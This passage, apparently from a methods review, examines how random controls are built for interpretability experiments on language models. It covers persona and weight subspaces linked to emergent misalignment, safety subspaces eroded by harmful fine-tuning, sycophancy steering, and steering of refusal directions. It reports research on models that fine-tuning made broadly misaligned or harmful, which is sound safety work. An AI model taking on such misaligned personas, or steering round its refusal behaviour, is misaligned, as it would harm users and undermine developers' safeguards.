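| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 86.9% |

The misalignment rate falls at a dose of 0.50 because hardly any answers are still coherent, but 87% of the coherent ones are misaligned. The random vector of equal length leaves most answers coherent.

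A fairer comparison is between the persona direction at 0.30 and the random vector at 0.50. The random vector damaged coherence more, but it produced 1.6% misaligned answers, compared with 45.4% for the persona direction. General disturbance is therefore unlikely to explain the persona direction's effect, although this control also used only one random vector.

The removal experiment is better evidence than the injection that fine-tuning relies on the subspace. The injected persona direction comes from prompts about reckless and cautious speakers, so adding it may work much like prompting the model to be reckless.

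### The same subspace in the weights

Nadaf also tried to stop the weights from writing to the persona subspace by training only the matrices that write to the residual stream and deleting the persona component from each gradient, which is used to compute the next weight update. Misalignment was 26.6% with this deletion and 26.7% without it. Keeping only the persona component of each gradient reduced misalignment to 11.5%.

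The subspace matters so much in the activations and so little in the gradient because an activation's component in the subspace can change even if no update writes to it. When PΔW = 0, the matrix still writes the component PWx, which changes when earlier layers supply a different x.

The filter may also have blocked very little. Nadaf measured the persona component of the weight changes in already fine-tuned models and found that it made up 0.3% of their squared length, no more than a random subspace of equal size would. Subtracting it did not reduce misalignment either. A null result from such a small intervention is weak evidence that the location doesn't matter.

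Nadaf built a different weight subspace, at rank 8, from the weight changes of three misaligned models, then prevented a new fine-tuning run from writing to it. This lowered the difference in log probability between misaligned and aligned answers to the same questions by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for a random subspace of equal rank. Averaging related questions first gives a drop of 0.647 for the learned subspace (p = 0.052).

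This gap is hard to interpret because the two constraints differed so much in strength. The learned subspace contained roughly a hundred times as much of the fine-tuning update's squared length as expected by chance, so the random constraint blocked only about a hundredth as much as the learned one. An effect 3.6 times as large is small compared with that difference.

### What the persona removal also removed

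Before running the experiment, Nadaf required that the model's rate of reckless financial advice, the narrow behaviour its training data taught, stay within five percentage points of its original value. Removing the persona subspace instead cut the rate from 90.2% to 0.0%, while removing the random subspace left it at 89.4%. The effect was specific to the persona subspace, but the intervention did not separate broad misalignment from the narrow behaviour.

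The size of this loss is partly due to how the narrow behaviour was measured. The measure used the same alignment score, with a threshold of 50 and questions about finance, so anything that makes answers more aligned in general will lower both rates. For the same reason, it is not reassuring that a model fine-tuned on harmless data kept its task at 100% under the removal.

Nadaf concludes that the experiment can't distinguish removing misalignment from removing the ability to represent a character at all. Telling these apart would require asking the model trained under the removal to play a villain, and scoring it on a measure that doesn't depend on alignment. The constraint on the rank-8 weight subspace weakened a similar ability, lowering a measure of how well the model could portray a capable bad author from 9.31 to 3.50. With the random constraint, the score was 9.56.

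All these results come from one model, in which emergent misalignment doesn't always follow the original pattern. When Nadaf fine-tuned it on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on the educational version of the same code, which should be the harmless control, gave 4.5–8.0%.

### Looking for a safety subspace

If a few directions in the weights encoded safety, developers could protect them during fine-tuning and let the rest change. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which developers had trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. A singular value decomposition of each matrix of differences gave perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the change they account for, and the top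 k formed the candidate safety subspace. The researchers built a second kind of candidate from models they had trained only on safe responses.

They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful conversations. They kept only the part of each update inside the candidate subspace and added it to the aligned model. One control used k directions picked at random from the full decomposition, and the other used the top k directions of a random matrix. The table shows the results when each subspace contained a quarter of the available directions. Harmfulness scores range from 1 to 5.

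| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Top quarter | Random quarters | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths accuracy | 13% | 21% | 16%, 17% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.11, 3.05 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2-7B, maths accuracy | 20% | 24% | 23%, 23% | 30% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91, 1.91 | 3.41 |

The top directions are more effective than random ones for both kinds of training. In Llama-3.2-1B, they produced 35% of the gain in maths and 39% of the rise in harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly influence behaviour in general and don't encode safety in particular. In this report's terms, the directions' effect is specific to the subspace but not behaviourally selective. In Llama-2-7B, their advantage over random directions looks larger for harmfulness than for maths, but the maths scores are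 too coarse to establish a difference.

This comparison is fairer than the one for persona removal because the strengths matched without any adjustment. The top directions and the random ones held about the same share of each update, and this share grew in proportion to the rank. The learned subspace still did better than the random controls, which were fairly demanding because a random quarter of the space contains on average a quarter of every direction, including the top ones.

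Ponkshe and colleagues also mixed 20% harmful data into the maths data and removed the top directions, the supposed safety subspace, from the resulting update. This reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced maths accuracy faster, so it was a worse way to reduce harm.

Their last test on the weights measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. If safety had its own subspace, alignment training and harmful fine-tuning should both change it, in opposite ways. All pairs of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the pair that overlapped most. For the aligned models, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most.

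These results count against the particular subspaces that developers might try to protect, but they don't rule out a much smaller one. The smallest candidate contained 1% of the directions, or about 40 in a 4,096-dimensional layer, and at that size the effects were too small to compare. The persona subspace had at most four directions at each layer, and Nadaf found it by comparing activations instead of weights. Removing it prevented broad misalignment but also eliminated what the model was supposed to learn. Like the results above, this is what one would expect if safety and other learning share directions.

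### Editing a few columns

*DV-Lens* takes a more targeted approach. It starts from a concept, such as mathematics, and a list of tokens that express it. It then calculates how a change in a weight matrix's output would affect the scores of those tokens, relative to the tokens of other concepts, after passing through all later layers. Averaging over many prompts gives a direction for each matrix, scaled here to a vector u of length 1. An edit changes a column w in one of two ways:

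ablation: w′ = w − λu(uᵀw),

steering: w′ = w + λ‖w‖u.

Ablation with λ = 1 is the usual removal, applied to a weight column instead of an activation. A swap ablates the original concept in some columns and steers other columns towards a different concept. In one case, steering a Granite model changed its completion of a sentence about Norbert Wiener's expertise from mathematics to music.

The experiments covered 21 models, ten concepts and edits to between 0.05% and 5% of the columns. The control edited the same number of other columns of similar length, in a random direction, and rescaled each change to match the length of the learned one. On average, the learned edits succeeded in 30.82% of cases and the random edits in 3.13%. When the edits covered the attention and MLP matrices together, the rates were 49.49% and 3.27%.

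Each learned edit had just one random counterpart, so *DV-Lens* does not treat the control as a null distribution. The average gap is convincing because it covers thousands of edits, but the control changed both the columns and the direction, so either could explain the gap. The learned direction also points, by construction, towards outputs that respond strongly, so a random change of equal length disturbs the predictions less. *DV-Lens* also chose λ to suit the learned edits, then used the same value for the random ones.

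The success measure also has limits. Steering and swapping count as successful only if the model names a particular new answer, which a random edit will rarely produce, but ablation counts as successful if the original answer is missing from the text. In one such success, the model changed a mosque's location from "the heart of Paris, France" to "the heart of Paris", which is weak evidence that it no longer knew the country. Some ablations also used λ = 8, which reverses and enlarges the component instead of removing it.

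### Editing a fact somewhere else

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a successful edit is evidence that the edited weights stored the fact. They used 652 facts that the model GPT-J completed correctly, and located each one with causal tracing. They added noise to the tokens that name the subject, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original MLP outputs at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

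To edit the fact, they used ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by

(probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before),

where both probabilities are those of the false answer. The average was 99% at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Yet tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

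Hase and colleagues found that facts were no easier to edit at layer 6 when tracing had located them there. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. When they erased or strengthened facts instead, or used other editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

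Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at others. This is possible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layer 5 adds 6 to the log odds of Paris over Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and layer 20 adds nothing. An edit that makes layer 20 add −10 will change the answer to Rome. Random edits of equal size at layer 20 will hardly affect the log odds, so the learned edit will outperform them however many are drawn, even though layer 20 does not store the fact. A rank-one edit may also work through a dormant pathway.

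Beating a random edit therefore shows that a particular change to those weights can control the answer. It doesn't show that the weights stored the fact before the edit or that the model normally retrieves it from them. It also doesn't show that they are a better place to edit than others, because the comparison is with a random change, not with the best change researchers could make elsewhere.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best change at other locations. They began with an earlier method for making Alpaca-7B more truthful. It trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and selects the 16 whose probes best distinguish true answers from false ones. It then adds to each selected head's output the average difference between that head's outputs on true and false answers. They compared these heads with 16 random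 sets of 16 heads, using vectors built the same way. The selected heads did much better, with a reported p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Ranking the selected set against only 16 random sets cannot produce a p-value that small, so it must come from another kind of test.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the average difference with an edit trained to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. At the selected heads, these edits worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices in every layer. But training the edits at the same random heads as before often worked just as well. The first comparison favoured the selected heads because the method used the same activations to choose them and to build their vectors. At heads where a probe can barely separate true from false answers, the average difference is probably mostly noise.

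Wang and Veitch picked 24 heads at random and found five where a trained edit to that head alone matched the larger fine-tuning run. None of the five had high probe accuracy, and they can't each be the single location of truthfulness. The originally selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers, but not in the answers the model wrote itself.

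## Studies that test the controls themselves

Wang and Veitch reached a different conclusion once they gave the random heads the same training as the selected ones. A change of control also removed an effect reported for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. The rewritten activation differs slightly from the original, and Gurnee (2024) reported that this error raised a language model's loss more than a random perturbation of equal length did. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse* (2024), the effect disappeared in two follow-up studies that replaced the random baseline. One of them, Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), used an improved set of comparison directions and found that the errors no longer disturbed the predictions unusually strongly.

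Whether an effect looks exceptional can depend on which set of random directions it is compared with. A few studies have measured how much this choice matters.

### Effect and angle at equal disturbance

Luo and colleagues tested a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. On 128 questions with two possible answers, the vector raised the logit of the answer that did not side with the user by an average of 4.23 relative to the other answer. They compared the vector with 320 draws from each of three control families: isotropic directions, directions inside the top eight principal components, and sign-randomised vectors built from partly reversed example pairs. All 960 draws caused the same disturbance on unrelated prompts.

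| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws that matched or beat 4.23 | Corrected p | Standard deviation of cosine with the steering vector | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, so the vector's average effect passed against the first two families but failed against the sign-randomised one. It would have passed against all three at the more common threshold of 0.05.

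The isotropic directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the steering vector's. A linear response would have given an average of about zero. Disturbance alone evidently made the model side with the user less. The disturbance-matched random vectors in *How Far Can You Steer?* had almost no average effect, so the baseline depends on the model and the behaviour.

Luo and colleagues then grouped the control directions by their cosine with the steering vector.

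| Average cosine | Directions | Average effect | Share of the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | 1.09 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (steering vector) | 1 | 4.23 | 100% |

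The effect clearly depends on direction, since vectors that point the opposite way reverse it. But as a direction's cosine with the steering vector increases, the effect rises steeply at first and then levels off. Directions with a cosine of 0.30, which are about 73 degrees away from the steering vector, had 73% of its effect on average. That average, 3.07, is higher than the largest effect among the 320 isotropic directions, 2.78, so a typical direction at this cosine would also have passed the isotropic test. Passing that test therefore doesn't rule out a wide range of other directions that might do almost as well as the steering vector.

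Matching on disturbance may explain part of the levelling-off. Suppose the model's predictions are ten times as sensitive to movement along the steering vector as to movement perpendicular to it, where sensitivity means vᵀFv. A direction at cosine c then disturbs the predictions less at a given length, so it receives a longer push. If its perpendicular part has no effect on the behaviour, its effect relative to the steering vector's is

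c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/10).

This gives 71% at a cosine of 0.3, 88% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.9, close to the measured 73%, 85% and 97%. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and the formula gives zero at a cosine of zero, where the measured effect was 29%. At equal length, the same assumptions would give 30%, 50% and 90%, a much steeper curve.

The cosine analysis was not preregistered, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model. The groups also mix the three families, which differ in more than cosine. Within the sign-randomised family alone, however, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94.

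### Why sign-randomised vectors are hard to beat

If d₁, …, dₙ are the differences between the activations in each pair, the steering vector points along their average. A sign-randomised vector is

v_random = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ,

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the labels meant nothing, reversing a pair would make no difference, and the steering vector would look like one more draw.

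As with label shuffling, the signs rarely balance. With 100 pairs, they typically add up to about 10 or −10, which leaves about a tenth of the average difference. Everything that varies between pairs shrinks to a similar extent, so this remainder can still make up much of the vector. Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for the spread of the cosine between the two vectors:

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

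where u is the steering vector scaled to length 1 and rms is the root mean square over pairs. A measures how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the steering vector. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more examples doesn't make the control less similar to the vector. In the audited case A was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. In simulations for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, all from Qwen models, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

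In the extreme case where every pair had exactly the same difference, A would be 1, and every sign-randomised vector would point along the steering vector or directly opposite. About half the draws would tie with the steering vector, giving a p-value of about 0.5, so a perfectly consistent contrast could never pass. In the example with 100 pairs, the randomised vectors would be only about a tenth as long as the real one before rescaling. Rescaling removes this difference in length, which is evidence that the labels are consistent.

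The four sign-randomised vectors that beat Luo and colleagues' steering vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. Because they were so similar to it, their better performance is poor evidence that the steering vector isn't specific. The p-value is still valid if the two texts in each pair would be interchangeable in the absence of a real effect, and Luo and colleagues do not conclude that it is wrong. However, it doesn't measure how the vector compares with directions that lack its content. They recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines with any control of this kind, since both can be computed from the stored activations alone.

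### Calibration with known positives

To pass the preregistered test against a family, the steering vector needed both a high average effect and a good result on the questions where it worked worst, measured by the seventh-smallest of the 128 changes. That change was −1.50, so on a few questions the vector made the model side with the user substantially more. The corrected p-values for this measure were 0.97, 0.87 and 0.79. Undoing the correction for three families implies that 310 of the 320 isotropic directions did at least as well. The vector therefore failed the full test against every family, although its average effect had passed against two.

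A failed test means little unless some vector can pass it, so Luo and colleagues ran four further tests with 512 items and 999 draws per family. A vector that makes the model continue English text in French passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Qwen, even the 26th-smallest of its 512 effects was 7.17. A vector against toxic text passed only in DeepSeek.

These successes show that the requirement for the worst items can be met. They are weaker evidence about the sign-randomised control, because Luo and colleagues changed its design to reverse exactly eight pairs in every block of 16. If every pair has the same component along the steering vector, balanced signs cancel that component completely, whereas independent signs leave some of it. The balanced version is therefore probably easier to beat. All three passing results also failed a check that slightly relaxed the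 assumption that pairs are interchangeable.

Luo and colleagues also measured the sensitivity of the test for the average. They computed the gradient of the behaviour score, which is the direction in which a small push changes the score fastest, and built vectors with a known cosine to it. At cosines of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, the average effects were 1.70, 2.50, 3.42, 3.94 and 4.27. Only the vectors at 0.20 reliably exceeded the 95th percentile of all three families. The real steering vector had a cosine of 0.154, so the test would probably miss an artificial vector with the same alignment. A cosine between 0.05 and 0.07 was enough to exceed all 320 draws when the comparison used only isotropic directions.

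The right response to a failed control depends on how sensitive the control is. If it misses an effect of known size, that is a reason to redesign the comparison before concluding that the learned direction has no special role.

Known positives are also needed to detect the opposite error, which *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured for sparse autoencoder features. Its test linked a feature to a token, such as a particular word, if that token followed unusually often when the feature was active. The test rejected all 16 artificial features, which included random directions and scrambled versions of real features. The study then removed each of the most strongly linked real features from the activation. If a feature contributes specifically to predicting its token, removing it should harm that prediction more than other predictions. This was true for 45% of the 405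 features the study could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of controls matched on how active they were.

The link was therefore informative, but rejecting every artificial feature did not make the accepted interpretations reliable. Some of the other 55% may still be correct, because removal may miss small effects. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* recommends reporting how often a test accepts null candidates, how often it accepts genuine ones, and how often an independent test supports the candidates it accepts.

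A better random control also can't show what an effective direction does. Gao and colleagues had found vectors that outperformed random ones by tracking an answer letter. Luo and colleagues checked their vector on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested two models with two scoring methods. Steering raised the score for correcting a mistaken user in all four combinations, and in three of them it also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right. This looks like a tendency to contradict the user, which no family of random directions would have revealed.

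### Covariance-matched draws

Researchers can make a control resemble real activations by using directions from the top principal components, or by using a covariance-matched draw, which reflects the spread of the activations along every direction. For a covariance-matched draw, they estimate the covariance matrix of the activations at the chosen layer and token position, draw a vector from a normal distribution with that covariance, and rescale it to length 1. The control then favours directions along which activations vary a lot.

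Drawing random directions to match the activations' covariance works poorly as a control if a single direction accounts for most of the variance. Suppose an activation has two coordinates with variances of 100 and 1. Half of all covariance-matched draws lie within six degrees of the first axis, so a thousand draws test little more than one direction.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found this problem in widely used models. The experiments tested whether a direction, such as one that separates refusals from compliance, lies inside a rank-3 subspace learned from moral content. A direction counted as related if the length of its component in the subspace, from 0 to 1, exceeded the 95th percentile for covariance-matched random draws. That percentile was 0.26 in OLMo-3, 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen,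 almost any random draw of this kind could look related to morality, and a real relationship could hardly be distinguished from chance.

One coordinate held 59% of the variance in Qwen and 32% in Llama, while the largest in OLMo held 1.4%. Qwen's 95th percentile matches a simple calculation, which gives 0.92 if a coordinate with 59% of the variance lies inside the subspace and the rest of the variance is spread thinly outside it.

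Reblitz-Richardson measured projections, not the effects of interventions, but in a removal experiment most of the same random draws would partly remove the same dominant coordinate. Earlier work that Reblitz-Richardson cites found that removing a few such coordinates disrupts transformers. The control could therefore do so much damage that removing a learned subspace with a real role would seem no more harmful than removing a random one.

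The proposed remedy is standardisation. Researchers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation across a sample of activations, then recompute both the learned directions and the random draws. Reblitz-Richardson tracked the result with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. It equals the number of dimensions if they all have the same variance and falls to 1 if one holds everything. Standardisation raised it from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen, from 1.5 to 89 in Llama and from 43 to 94 in OLMo. OLMo served as the check on the remedy, because its activations had no dominant coordinate to begin with, and it gave the same verdict before and after.

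Standardisation can also mislead, because it flattens differences in variance that the model may use. Another remedy is to project out every coordinate that holds more than 5% of the variance. In one comparison, the two methods gave opposite results. The refusal direction scored 0.20 and the controls 0.10 after standardisation, but 0.21 and 0.45 to 0.55 after projection. Reblitz-Richardson treats such a disagreement as a sign that the measurement can't be made reliable at that position, and recommends changing the position or the prompt format.

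A different failure appeared in OLMo at the last token before the model's reply. Reblitz-Richardson took directions learned from moral content, which should be related to one another, and tested each against the subspace spanned by the others. They scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the random draws' 95th percentile of 0.557, so they would have been wrongly classified as unrelated.

No single coordinate dominated at this token, and standardisation lowered the random value only to 0.52. The value stayed high because the space had few effective dimensions. The participation ratio was 14.7, and by the k/d rule a random direction in 14.7 dimensions would have a component of about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 in a rank-3 subspace. A low score for refusal at this position doesn't show whether refusal and morality are related. Counting dimensions doesn't replace testing a known positive, however. In GPT-OSS-20B,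 the participation ratio was similarly low, but the moral directions scored 0.53 against 0.48 for the random draws.

In another of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, a random control revealed a fault in the outcome measure. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for harmfulness had appeared to switch 23% of its replies between refusal and compliance. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the steering with vectors half as long as the activation and equal to it in length, the harmfulness direction switched none of 100 replies. The 95th percentile for random directions was 61% at the shorter length and 83% at the longer. The harmfulness direction had consistently strengthened the model's existing preference for refusal or compliance. The random directions had pushed that preference towards zero, where a small change is enough to switch the reply. Counting switched replies therefore gave a higher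 score to disruption than to a consistent effect.

### Typical geometry and scrambled labels

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used both covariance-matched and shuffled-label directions as controls, and the two led to different conclusions. The experiments tested whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence in which an expert recommends a wrong option. With this cue, the three main models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the cue.

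Eftekharizadeh compared activations under cues that named different wrong options, and used the differences to learn directions that encode which option the cue named. The intervention removed the relevant direction at the last token of the question, and its effect was measured on the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation. An effect of 1 means that the intervention changed this prediction as much as changing the cue would.

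The covariance-matched control tests whether any direction typical of the activations has the same effect. The shuffled-label control tests whether the fitting procedure has the same effect without information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh built it by randomly relabelling the options for each training question and refitting the directions to the same activation differences.

In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the learned direction had 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. Removing the covariance-matched direction had a smaller effect in all three runs, even though it changed the activation about 1.9 times as much. But removing the shuffled-label direction changed the activation about as much as removing the learned direction and produced 61% to 76% of its effect. The result did not count as specific to the cue, because a rule set in advance required the upper 95% confidence limit for this share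 to be below 50%.

The result would have passed the covariance-matched control. But the shuffled-label control uses the same data as the learned direction, as the sign-randomised vectors of Luo and colleagues did, and may retain some of the same content. The cosine between the two directions would help to distinguish a procedure that works without the cue from a control that still contains it. Relabelling each question separately also created three to four times as many distinct pairs of options as the real training data had. The experiment's three runs provide too few control draws for a null distribution, and its confidence intervals describe variation between questions.

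A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, satisfied the rule, but only for interchange. In that intervention, the learned direction moved the activation roughly three times as far as the shuffled-label direction and twelve times as far as the covariance-matched one. As the three-dimensional example showed, directions of equal rank and unit length can still move an activation by different distances in an interchange. Eftekharizadeh reports this imbalance alongside the pass and does not treat the pass as clean evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

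Another experiment separated the general effect of swapping activations from the effect of their content. Copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation moved the prediction by 0.194, and copying them from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. Eftekharizadeh traced this first result to misaligned token positions, but correcting the alignment still left the difference between the two cues indistinguishable from zero.

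### Rejecting states that any disturbance moves

Most studies average the effects of random interventions over many inputs. In *Prune to Probe*, Qi and Jiang (2026) used random interventions on each input to decide whether to trust a measurement. They wanted to stop a reasoning model once its answer was settled, because such models often generate thousands more tokens after producing an answer.

They looked for coordinates inside the late MLP layers that encourage the model to continue after an answer but are not needed to complete it. In Qwen3-8B, they chose 256. Once the model has stated an answer, the method briefly sets these coordinates to zero and measures the stop margin h, the logit of the token that ends the reasoning minus the highest logit of any other token. It repeats the measurement with two random sets of coordinates, matched by layer and number. With B for no intervention,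 T for the chosen coordinates and R₁ and R₂ for the random sets, it computes

c = h_T − max(h_R₁, h_R₂),

d = max(|h_R₁ − h_B|, |h_R₂ − h_B|).

If the margin is negative without any intervention, the method stops the model only if c is at least 6 and d is at most 0.75. Otherwise it discards the altered computation and lets the model continue from its original cache.

Suppose the margin is −8 without an intervention and 1 with the chosen coordinates removed. If the two random sets give −7.6 and −8.3, then c is 8.6 and d is 0.4, so the model stops. If one random set gives −5 instead, c falls to 6 and d rises to 3, so the model continues. Subtracting the random effect would leave a large difference in both cases, but the cap on d excludes the second because a model that responds so strongly to an arbitrary disturbance may respond to the chosen coordinates for the same reason. A similar standard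 would exclude a comparison in which removing 738 random directions already ruins BERT's accuracy.

On 512 attempts at held-out maths problems, this rule stopped Qwen3-8B early 86 times, always with a correct answer, and saved 2.6% of the reasoning tokens overall. When Qi and Jiang replaced the chosen coordinates with a third random set, the checks saved no tokens.

The cap on d had to be recalibrated for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. In one test, the rule stopped three attempts that would otherwise have ended correctly. All three had large values of c, between 8.4 and 9.4, and values of d between 0.47 and 0.56, within the original cap. After seeing these results, Qi and Jiang lowered the cap to 0.4375 and tested it on 256 new problems, where all 54 early stops were correct.

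Two random sets are a very small sample. If the chosen coordinates were no different from random ones, they would produce the highest of the three margins a third of the time, so the rule depends heavily on the requirement that c be at least 6. A sensitive state could also pass the cap if neither random set happened to affect it. The signal indicates an answer's stability rather than its correctness. On multiple-choice questions, c distinguished correct from incorrect answers no better than chance, and 71 of the 190 answers the method accepted early were wrong.

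### A random baseline for selectivity

Random controls usually address subspace specificity, but *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) applies one to behavioural selectivity. Huang removed each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads one at a time and chose the five whose removal most harmed a simple copying task. On new examples, removing one of these heads lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 random sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. No random set had an average drop as large as that of the chosen heads, so p was 0.001 in each comparison.

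To measure selectivity, Huang subtracted each set's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the chosen heads and averaged 0.011 for random sets, but the random sets varied so much that p was 0.078. With more examples, the chosen heads' difference fell to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. The chosen heads were unusually important for copying, but the larger test did not show that they were unusually selective.

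Huang calculated the controls from the 144 single-head effects, so a thousand draws required no further runs of the model. The comparison therefore uses average effects of removing one head at a time, and could miss heads that compensate for one another, as the blocks in MambaVision did.

A matched control also can't reveal a mistake that affects both sides of the comparison. Huang found existing code that zeroed part of the attention output after the layer had mixed all the heads together. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.06 with those from the correct procedure, and the two procedures shared none of their top five heads. Random heads tested with the faulty code would have been subject to the same error.

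### Choosing among control families

The table lists the main families of controls, including the cross-task and trained controls from interchange experiments. Each family holds different properties fixed, so a result that holds up against several families rules out more explanations than one that holds up against thousands of draws from a single family.

| Control family | What it preserves | What it helps to rule out | How it can mislead |
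|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, equal rank or length | Layer, position, operation, and rank or length | Any push or removal of this kind has the effect | Removes far less than a learned subspace, or disturbs the output less at equal length; almost always nearly perpendicular to the learned direction |
| Isotropic, equal disturbance | Change in predictions on unrelated prompts | General disruption of the predictions | The match may fail on other prompts; directions far from the learned one might pass too |
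| Top principal components | The directions of greatest variance | Any high-variance direction has the effect | May contain part of the learned direction |
| Covariance-matched | The spread of activations along every direction | Any direction typical of the activations has the effect | One dominant coordinate makes the draws nearly identical |
| Sign-randomised differences | Example pairs and the averaging procedure | The procedure works without consistent labels | Draws can nearly copy the learned vector, and consistent examples make this worse |
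| Shuffled labels with refitting | Activation data and the fitting procedure | The fitted direction works without the concept | May retain the concept; the changes may differ in size |
| Subspace from another task | Rank and a role in some real task | Any subspace the model uses has the effect | The two inputs may barely differ within it, which makes the swap weak |
| Subspace trained on arbitrary answers | The search and its flexibility | A search can produce any answer | Arbitrary answers may be harder to produce than plausible ones |
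| Random heads or coordinates | Layer, number and type of component | Any similar components have the effect | Components may compensate for one another; faulty code affects both sides |
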